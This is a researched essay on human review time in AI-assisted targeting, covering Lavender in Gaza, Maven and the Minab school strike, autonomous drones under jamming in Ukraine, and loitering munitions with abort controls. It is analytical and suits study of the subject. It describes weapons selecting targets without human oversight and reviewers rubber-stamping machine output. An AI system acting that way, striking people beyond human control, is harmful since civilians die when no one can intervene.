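Lavender marks people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They describe a program that learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people.

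In earlier wars, before the army would bomb someone's home, officers had to investigate at length, cross-checking the evidence that he was a senior militant, finding his address and establishing when he was there. According to the sources, the army dropped this requirement for junior militants about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that 90% were right about the person's link to Hamas. Officers then no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each result.

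An officer whom the magazine calls B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Only B. appears to have given the 20-second figure, but other sources agreed that confirming the target was a man was the only check on a junior target's identity. Expected civilian deaths were assessed as well. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 such deaths for each junior militant, a limit that commanders set, not Lavender.

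Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a man's voice, but the officers knew that Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police officers, militants' relatives and people using a militant's old phone, and most of these were men too. Spending another two minutes on the same check would not have exposed these mistakes. To find them, B. would have needed to look at the underlying intelligence, just as the participants in Holbrook's experiment needed a second look at the image.

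The 10% error rate may also be an underestimate. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. But the army measured the rate on one sample, and B. said the army lowered the required score on days when it was short of targets. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so the error rate probably rose when commanders were pressing hardest for more names.

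The information also went out of date. People in Gaza changed phones often, and the army preferred to strike militants at home, so it mattered who was in the house when the bomb fell. Sources said that bombs sometimes hit a home when the target was elsewhere, because nobody had checked in real time. Mines and long-range autonomous weapons also raise the problem of outdated judgements, but in Gaza a person had approved each strike.

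Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." Another argued that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time ("you don't want to invest manpower and time in it"), which is a judgment about priorities rather than about what was possible. He also said that war leaves no time to investigate every target.

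### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that an analyst must independently verify every target. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack.

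The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that the magazine obtained. The speaker, who headed the AI centre in the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, described a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in May 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Both accounts of the checks could be accurate, because the military was describing what its directives require and the officers were describing what they did.

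*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza depend on faulty data and inexact approximations. Israel's military has itself announced that it uses software to produce targets quickly, but the claims about how little time officers spent on each person rest on anonymous testimony, though it is detailed and first-hand.

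### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States began an AI programme called Project Maven in the 2010s. Google left it in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over the work. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the resulting Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. The system classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

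A drafted justification saves a lawyer time, but it also gives her a conclusion before she has worked through the case. Stewart and Hinds had raised the same concern about ready-made military plans.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The most detailed account of how they chose the targets is a Bloomberg investigation, which appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some of whom took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The officials said that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that Maven did much of this work in several minutes.

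That saving applies to one stage. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally also help approve a strike, and nobody has reported how long they spent on each target in Iran. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

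### The school in Minab

Two of the missiles fired that day hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

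An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military, and planners entered the site into Maven with the other candidate targets. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images of that age should have shown the walls and the pitch.

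The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a combination of failures. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The intelligence was old, and the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who assess risks to civilians. Some Central Command personnel also relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why those personnel expected this.

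Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Paro and Yirak add in *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* that Palantir's chief technology officer has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate.

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, a precaution the law requires. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

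| Claim about Minab | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a working school, separate from the base | Satellite images and the school's website |
| American missiles hit it | The UN mission and officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry |
| The targeting database still listed the site as military | Officials involved in the inquiry |
| The site emerged from Maven as a recommended first-day target | People involved in the inquiry, all unnamed |
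| Staff relied too much on Maven | The same officials' judgement; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Software selected the school without human approval | No evidence |
| A slower review would have caught the error | Unknown |

The known error began when people failed to update a record. Former military officials cited by Military Times therefore blame "humans — not AI". David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, but this weakness probably played no part, because the site came from a database.

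But a human error in the data does not rule out that the software and the pace also contributed. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people passed the site along partly because they thought Maven had checked it. That is automation bias, combined with a mistake about what the software did. Nobody has established whether the same staff, with more time and no Maven, would have questioned the database.

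### How many reviewers would it take?

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI could propose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An illustrative calculation shows how far extra staff could solve this problem. It combines the 1,000 targets in Iran with B.'s 20 seconds in Gaza and two longer review times, and does not describe what either military did.

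| Review time per target | Total work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, who finishes in under six hours |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14, working without pause |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84, working without pause |

Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts if each review lasted 20 minutes, and 250 people if each lasted two hours. Those are small numbers for a military that can strike that many targets in a day.

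For a planned attack, even this overstates the difficulty, because the review can start well before the first missile is fired. Over ten eight-hour working days, five people can spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets. The Pentagon had people whose job included such checks, but Bloomberg's sources said that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Over the same ten days, ten people could spend 48 minutes on each target, while one person could spend less than five.

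Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the 2022 strategy behind them, which called for mapping where civilians are in real time and analysing risks more closely before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Bloomberg's sources, however, were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

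In Gaza, giving 20 minutes to each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender marked would take about 12,300 hours, or a little over 15 days for 100 reviewers working eight hours a day. The army's targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. Twenty minutes is much less than the old investigations took, but 60 times as long as B. spent. So for fixed sites and long lists, whether an army can review targets more slowly depends largely on how many staff it has and whether it chooses to use them this way.

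Laurie Blank, who advised the Pentagon's general counsel from 2022 to 2024, makes a similar distinction about Iran. She told Bloomberg, in a remark that NDTV reproduces, that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from haste in the middle of combat, especially "when the operations are launched by choice".

### What extra staff cannot supply

The calculation wrongly treats all reviewers as interchangeable. An army can move analysts between desks, but training a lawyer to advise on targeting takes years. If one target in five needs an hour of legal advice, a list of 1,000 requires 200 hours of lawyers' time, or 25 lawyers working eight hours each on the same day. Commanders planning a surprise attack may also want to limit how many people know about it.

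More reviewers do not help if they all consult the same record. Fourteen people checking the old database would all have seen Minab listed as a military site. Someone needed to order a new image, search the internet for the address or find the analyst's note from 2019. These steps can take longer than 20 minutes, but most of that time is spent waiting, and a reviewer can work on other targets meanwhile.

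Adding reviewers also does little to shorten the review of a single target. If a rocket crew will drive away in five minutes and a proper check takes 20, fourteen reviewers are no faster than one unless they can divide the check. If they can't, commanders have to accept a quicker check or let the crew go. Quéguiner described this problem of "emerging targets" in 2006, long before Maven.

Stewart and Hinds argue for tactical patience because some information does not exist until enough time has passed. More analysts or faster software cannot speed up the observation of a daily routine. Their main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The head of Central Command at the time explained afterwards, "We did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life".

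A commander whose forces have killed ten civilians has a reason to blame a lack of time, so his explanation should be treated with some caution. The strike was based on a mistaken identification. Watching longer would have helped only if it had produced evidence of the mistake and someone had taken that evidence seriously, but it would have given the crew a better chance of finding such evidence.

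Tactical patience would have been much less risky at Minab than in Kabul, where American forces believed that waiting was dangerous. The target at Minab was a building that had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose the day of the attack. Stewart and Hinds argue that patience matters "throughout the decision-making chain", not just before someone fires. The Minab strike supports their argument, because the best opportunities to catch the error came when staff updated the database and prepared the target list. By the time a crew launched the missiles, it had little reason to question the target.

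### Does faster analysis free time for judgement?

Defenders of decision-support software reply that it gives people more time to think. If Maven reduces hours of list-making to minutes, staff can spend those hours looking at recent images and asking lawyers about doubtful cases. Zhou and Greipl (2024) partly agree in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, a post on the ICRC's blog. They say that careful use of such systems can speed up analysis and help armed forces comply with the law, for example by gathering online information about where civilians are. They also say that users need adequate time to question the software's output, or they become a "human rubber stamp". In 2025 the ICRC formally recommended preserving tactical patience for the same reason.

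Since the strike on Minab, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Such a check could compare 1,000 sites with recent satellite images overnight and flag the doubtful ones for human review. If it flagged 30 sites and each took an hour to review, four people could finish in a day. This would be a good use of machine speed, but staff would have to remember that the function can miss errors.

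So far, commanders seem to have used the time saved mainly to strike more targets. B. recalled constant pressure in Gaza: "Bring us more targets." Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the researchers Renic and Schwarz, who conclude that "target expansion, not refinement" is both the purpose and the result of such systems. Their conclusion fits the Gaza testimony well, but it goes too far as a claim about all decision-support software, since an army could use the same program to shorten its list. In Iran, the administration ordered an overwhelming assault, and Maven made it easier to carry out without more staff.

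Evidence from an earlier campaign, in Somalia, is also discouraging. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Project Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) gives Shabibi's figures for Somalia, which come from the monitoring group Airwars. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before that and 153 in the two years after. The civilian deaths it documented rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike.

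These figures do not prove that Maven caused the increase. In the same period, the United States loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. But if faster analysis gave people more time to protect civilians, the extra time was not enough to offset those changes.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign it before they fully integrate AI targeting systems. It recommends that allied governments agree which judgements must stay with people, and use AI to improve oversight as well as to find targets. Armed forces that want to use the time saved to improve judgement would also need a rule about workload, such as a limit on how many targets one reviewer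 may approve in a shift. Without such a rule, a commander under pressure can use that time to request more targets.

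## Ukrainian and Russian drones that attack after losing contact

Ukrainian and Russian forces jam each other's radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach a target. A pilot may then have enough time to stop an attack but no way to reach the drone, whereas the people who approved strikes in Gaza and Iran often had little time to judge them. Engineers on both sides have responded to the jamming with software that finishes the attack without the pilot. Most of it steers the drone to a target that a person has already picked. But some Russian drones seem to pick their own targets, and Ukraine is testing weapons that do the same.

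### From the pilot's lock to the strike

A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives, by watching live video from its camera. Jammers drown out the drone's connection to its pilot with radio noise. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukraine's own drones.

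Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its approach. CSIS describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most common Ukrainian systems:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code and flies the drone towards the target area.
2. If jamming disrupts the connection on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
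3. The pilot finds a target on the video, confirms it by eye and locks on.
4. The software takes over the steering. While the connection lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections.
5. If jamming then cuts the connection, the drone completes the attack alone.

A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law does similar work and costs $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network continually updates the target's outline.

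Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses a simpler method. According to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), the drone's standard software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without recognising what it is. If a bus passed close to a military truck that the operator had marked, software like this could follow the bus instead.

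### How long the drone is on its own

CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise and lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. If a drone flew at, say, 25 metres per second towards a vehicle whose jammer covered the last 250 metres, it would take 10 seconds to cross the jammed area.

| Distance at which the pilot locks on | Time before the link fails | Time without a link |
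|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2 s | 10 s |
| 1 km | 30 s | 10 s |
| 2 km | 70 s | 10 s |

The pilot can reconsider an attack only until the link to the drone fails, which happens before the drone hits. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, so a pilot who locks on at 300 metres has no real chance to reconsider, while one who locks on at 1 km has nearly half a minute. Software that can lock on from farther away can therefore give the pilot more time, as long as jamming affects only the last stretch of the flight.

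Halving the drone's speed gives the pilot twice as long to reconsider before the link fails, but the drone then spends 20 seconds in the jammed area instead of 10. If a wide-area jammer has already cut the link, slowing down lengthens the time between the pilot's judgement and the strike without giving anyone more time to intervene.

Ten seconds is short, but the situation at the target can change in that time. A car at 40 km/h covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, so it could drive up to the target after the pilot can no longer intervene. An artillery shell could also arrive in that interval.

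### What the software adds

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The gain is smaller for the best pilots, who hit 30–50% of the time without help. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* cites a report that even novices can become up to four times more effective.

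The CSIS study draws on interviews with people who fly these drones and companies that sell them, rather than on controlled trials. According to the study, operators accept a hit within a "reasonable" radius, which may mean striking a tank but not its weakest point. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), industry figures say that the software often still needs improvement and that results depend on conditions.

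Even if the estimates are too high, both armies have found the software useful enough to buy in bulk. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones that year. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance spread widely to FPV drones in 2025 and to fixed-wing drones in 2026. The fixed-wing drones attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone.

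### Marking a target and choosing one

An FPV drone that follows a truck its pilot marked is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and neither is a missile that homes on a chosen target. The pilot selected the truck, even if the drone later loses contact. Ukraine says that a person must make every decision to strike, and these drones can meet that condition.

The boundary is less clear when the software also corrects the pilot's choice. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his guidance system had been trained on cars and motorcycles. If he places the marker 2 or 3 km from a car, the software adjusts to the car. This improves his aim when there is only one car on the road, but when three are close together, the software may be selecting which one to hit.

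A drone clearly counts as an autonomous weapon when a person gives it an area to search and the software picks the target. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that it was working towards missions in which drones would find and attack targets inside a set zone without communication. Its software can recognise tanks and artillery, but also infantry, civilian cars and minivans.

In March 2025, CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War (2025), another American research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. Evidence from captured Russian drones has since made both conclusions look out of date.

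### Drones that may choose for themselves

The best-documented example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 km. Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. They carried a small Nvidia computer, reportedly with a neural network that recognises objects in video.

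The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody controlled the later drones in flight. A drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio, so the missing modem does not prove that the drones chose their own targets. The computer and its software make it much more likely that they did, and Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

She also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. This is weaker evidence because an operator may have redirected the seven drones. V2Us recovered after that date still had modems.

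In early July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Russian Molniya drone with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him saying he had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U. He has also reported that Russia uses the Geran Seeker, a long-range drone with automatic target recognition, around the city of Zaporizhzhia. The evidence for another Russian drone, the MS001, is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* relies on a Ukrainian general's LinkedIn post.

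Manufacturers' claims also need checking. The upgraded version of Russia's Lancet attack drone reportedly has better automatic guidance, and the Lancet's maker promoted footage of a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar's think tank that the flight path looked more like that of a drone steered by a person.

Accounts differ on whether Ukraine's Hornet, a drone that attacks Russian supply trucks, selects its own targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that it can independently select its target, even without a connection. Trench Art's *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026) likewise describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for trucks as far as 100 miles from the front.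 But The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, describes only a terminal lock.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. These tests are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's statement that people make every decision to strike, unless activating a drone counts as that decision.

| System | Who selects the target | Main evidence |
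|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones with terminal guidance | The pilot | Pilots' accounts and a demonstration to CSIS |
| Standard Russian Molniya | The operator | Bondar's study of published Russian and Ukrainian sources |
| Ukrainian Hornet | Disputed | Conflicting descriptions by analysts |
| Later Russian V2U | Probably the drone | Recovered drones with a computer but no modem |
| Modified Russian Molniya | Probably the drone, near a place its operator chose | Wreckage and code that Ukrainian experts examined |
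| Ukrainian systems in Crimea | The drone, in tests | Fedorov's statement |

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 km from the front. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) carried the regional authorities' first report, which did not mention AI and listed two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. Later reports list three dead: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

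Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers and experts believed the drone had chosen its own final target. According to their account, as summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Russian operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was to pick the exact target. The drone hit the wall of a nearby building instead of the tanks and exploded. The blast scattered fragments around the area, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

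Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the newspaper's investigation, lists the evidence. About six drones flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. The drones that investigators examined had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's commands. At least one held unencrypted images of the terrain and code showing which objects to attack.

The code is the most important evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna alone would not prove that the drone chose its target, because it might have followed a programmed route. Nvidia confirmed that it made the photographed computers, but this does not show what the software did.

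The evidence also has gaps. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The experts who read the code work for or alongside one side in the war. Bondar was reasonably cautious, telling the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of AI killing civilians if the findings are confirmed. The deaths and the Russian strike are well established, and probably nobody was steering the drone. It is plausible that software had selected a tank, but this is harder to check.

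If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone probably meets the ICRC's definition, because its sensors determined which object it would strike. But a person had already narrowed the choice to one petrol station, and that decision put civilians in danger. A pilot with live video might have flown over the wall and hit the propane tanks, which could have killed more people, but could also have seen people at the pumps and turned away. Without a link, whoever launched the drone had to decide before knowing who would be there when it arrived.

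The day after the newspaper published its investigation, Reuters wrote that fully autonomous weapons "are not known to be used against human targets" (published in The Straits Times as *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). The two accounts are compatible because the drone's intended target was a tank of gas, although the attack also affected people at the petrol station.

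### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

Ukraine has built faster interceptors with AI terminal guidance to destroy Russia's jet-powered drones, according to The Strategist. These interceptors steer themselves in the final approach because of speed as well as jamming. At an illustrative closing speed of 250 metres per second, the interceptor and its target cover the last kilometre between them in four seconds. With a two-second signal delay, the pilot sees them 500 metres further apart than they are.

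Letting software steer the final approach is easier to justify when an interceptor attacks a drone than in a strike on a road, because the target has no crew and the pilot can select it before handing over control. The remaining dangers are that the interceptor hits a friendly aircraft or that debris falls on someone.

The Fourth Law told CSIS that it wanted to go further and station small drones in front of a trench to watch the sky with their cameras. A drone that detected an attacking FPV drone would take off and destroy it without waiting for a command, which would make it an autonomous weapon. At 25 metres per second, an FPV drone detected 300 metres away arrives in 12 seconds, so the soldiers in the trench would have little time to approve the attack. A ship's crew facing a missile is in a similar position, although a small drone is harder to tell apart from friendly ones.

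Automated gun turrets raise a more serious problem when they are meant for use against people. In Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, Fedorov says that sensors, drones and machine guns on automated turrets could replace most frontline infantry. He does not say whether the guns would fire at people without a command, which the ICRC wants states to ban. The argument that an operator has only seconds to decide is much weaker here. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second takes more than two minutes to cover 200 metres, long enough for an operator to look at him and see whether he is trying to surrender. A fixed turret can also be connected to its operator by cable, so jamming would not necessarily cut the link.

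### Intervening without a link

With terminal guidance, the timely intervention the ICRC wants can mean that an operator watches the target until jamming cuts the signal, and calls off the attack if a civilian appears. Once the signal is lost, only limits set earlier can prevent a mistake.

When an enemy jams an FPV drone, the pilot loses a link that the designers provided, whereas the makers of the later V2U left the link out. This difference matters because the ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse when the user chose that weapon. The same reasoning should apply to choosing a weapon that cannot receive an order to stop.

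A drone could carry a receiver that accepts an encrypted stop command and never transmits. Unlike a drone without a modem, it would give the enemy a signal to jam, and jamming might block the command. But the drone would be no easier to jam off course, because it would not need the signal to fly. The harder problem is that the operator would need another source of information, such as a reconnaissance drone, to know when to send the command.

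### Should a jammed drone give up?

The simplest way to keep a person in control is to make the drone abort when it loses contact. For Ukraine, this would defeat the purpose of the software. A jammer with a radius of 250 metres would protect a tank from every radio-controlled drone programmed this way. Mex told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away without the guidance system. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Fedorov argues that using machines "wherever possible" saves Ukrainian soldiers' lives.

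This is a strong argument for finishing an attack on a target that a person has already marked. The pilot's judgement is usually only seconds old, and the alternative may be to send several more drones. The argument does not show that a drone should find its own target when no one has marked one. Cruise control is a compromise in which the drone keeps flying through the jamming and the pilot chooses a target once the connection returns.

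Armed forces could therefore let a drone continue only if a person had locked on to a specific target and the strike would follow within, for example, 30 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the drone would cover 750 metres in that time, three times the radius of the jammer in the example. In a town, commanders could shorten the limit or require the drone to abort. The rule would prevent more strikes where Russia jams a wide area and the drone loses contact several kilometres from its target.

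Another option is to keep the link by using a fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so radio jamming has no effect on it. Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, which reduces the explosive load and flight time. Even so, Fedorov, who was still minister at the time, said in Kauno diena's *Fedorovas* that Ukraine's purchases of fibre-optic and mid-range drones in 2026 had already reached three times the previous year's level. Near the front, an army can therefore protect a drone from jamming without giving up human control.

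A cable is hardly practical for a Hornet 100 miles behind the front. At that distance, drones can relay signals to one another, as Russian drones have increasingly done since Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network. Relaying makes jamming harder but not impossible, and it requires enough drones in the right places.

If Ukraine insisted that a person mark every target, it would lose most in these long-range attacks. Mistakes are also easier to make in them, because armies carry supplies in ordinary trucks and vans that look like civilian ones. Limiting the software to tanks and missile launchers would protect civilian drivers much better, but the drones could then not attack most of the supply traffic they are meant to stop.

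## Loitering munitions with an abort, and other designs that give people time

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target. Because it can circle for hours, it often has no technical need to strike before a person has looked at the target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells both models that wait for a person and models that do not.

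### Harpy and Harop

Harpy detects radar signals and, once it has identified an enemy radar, dives at it without anyone's approval. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". IAI adds on its website that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a page by a partner company, gives a mission time of up to nine hours.

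Harpy therefore has both timing problems, because nobody reviews the dive and the decision to launch may have been made nine hours earlier. Its narrow target profile helps, since an air-defence radar is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one at the end of the flight. But the crew of a mobile radar could drive it into a village during the flight, and the radar's signal would not reveal the people living next to it.

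Harop uses a camera instead. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), it can also stay in the air for nine hours, searching a designated area for tanks, air defences, command posts and supply depots. The last two may be ordinary buildings that an army has taken over, so someone needs to judge each one. In a press release about a naval version, IAI (2017) says that an operator in a control shelter can order or abort the attack in real time and choose its exact timing.

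The brochure says that Harop has a "man-in-the-loop attack" and that a remote operator supervises it and may abort. The first phrase could mean that the operator must order the attack, and the second that Harop attacks unless the operator stops it. Harop is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition only if it dives without waiting for the operator's order.

The smaller Mini Harpy carries both kinds of seeker, and IAI offers buyers a choice between having a person in the loop and fully autonomous operation "as an option". IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists an ability to abort and attack again. The defence publisher Janes quotes the company as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment". Since the same aircraft can fly in either mode, its speed does not require taking the person out of the loop. Buyers may still want the autonomous mode because an enemy can jam the link,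 or because they have too few operators.

These are a manufacturer's claims. The brochures contain no figures on how often crews have called off an attack or how late in the dive they can still do so.

### Three groups of controls

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), sorts the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three groups. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use limit its targets, where and for how long it operates, and its effects. They also include fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment keep civilians out of the area or keep the user informed about who is in it. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

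Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three, in proportions that depend on the weapon, the place and the user. Where one kind is weak, the others have to be stricter.

| Design | Group | Timing problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each strike | Human–machine interaction | Both | A working link and more operators |
| Hold or go-around before the dive | Human–machine interaction | Too fast to stop | The target may escape or shoot back |
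| Display that shows reasons | Human–machine interaction | Too fast to stop | Reading time, and possibly false confidence |
| Earlier warning from better sensors | Environment | Too fast to stop | Extra aircraft or sensors |
| Exclusion zone or barriers | Environment | Judgement out of date | The attacker must control the area |
| Short activation window | Weapon parameters | Judgement out of date | Missed targets and more launches |
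| Small geographic box | Weapon parameters | Judgement out of date | The attacker must know roughly where the target is |
| Cap on strikes | Weapon parameters | Too fast to stop | Weak defence against a mass attack |
| Safe behaviour on silence | Weapon parameters | Both | Jamming can end the attack |

### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point the weapon cannot pass until a person approves. It deals with both timing problems, because the weapon has to wait and the person judges the target shortly before the strike.

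Boulanin and colleagues, adapting a scale by Daniele Amoroso and others, distinguish four degrees of human choice. A person may pick every target, choose from a list the weapon proposes, approve a target the weapon has selected, or only be able to veto its strike. The middle two count as remote control only if she deliberates. If she rubber-stamps the machine's choice, Boulanin and colleagues say the weapon could be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. The 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza show that a human approval step can stop very little.

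Gates also need people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied how many people it takes to run robots safely:

People needed = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1 safety officer

Ten munitions with one payload each would need 21 people, but industry is moving toward fewer operators. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy software integrated into uncrewed launched-effects system by AV*, reports that two American companies are preparing software that would let one operator supervise a group of Mayhem 10 strike drones as they search, track and attack. One person cannot examine many targets that appear at once, so a human check before each strike would slow the group considerably.

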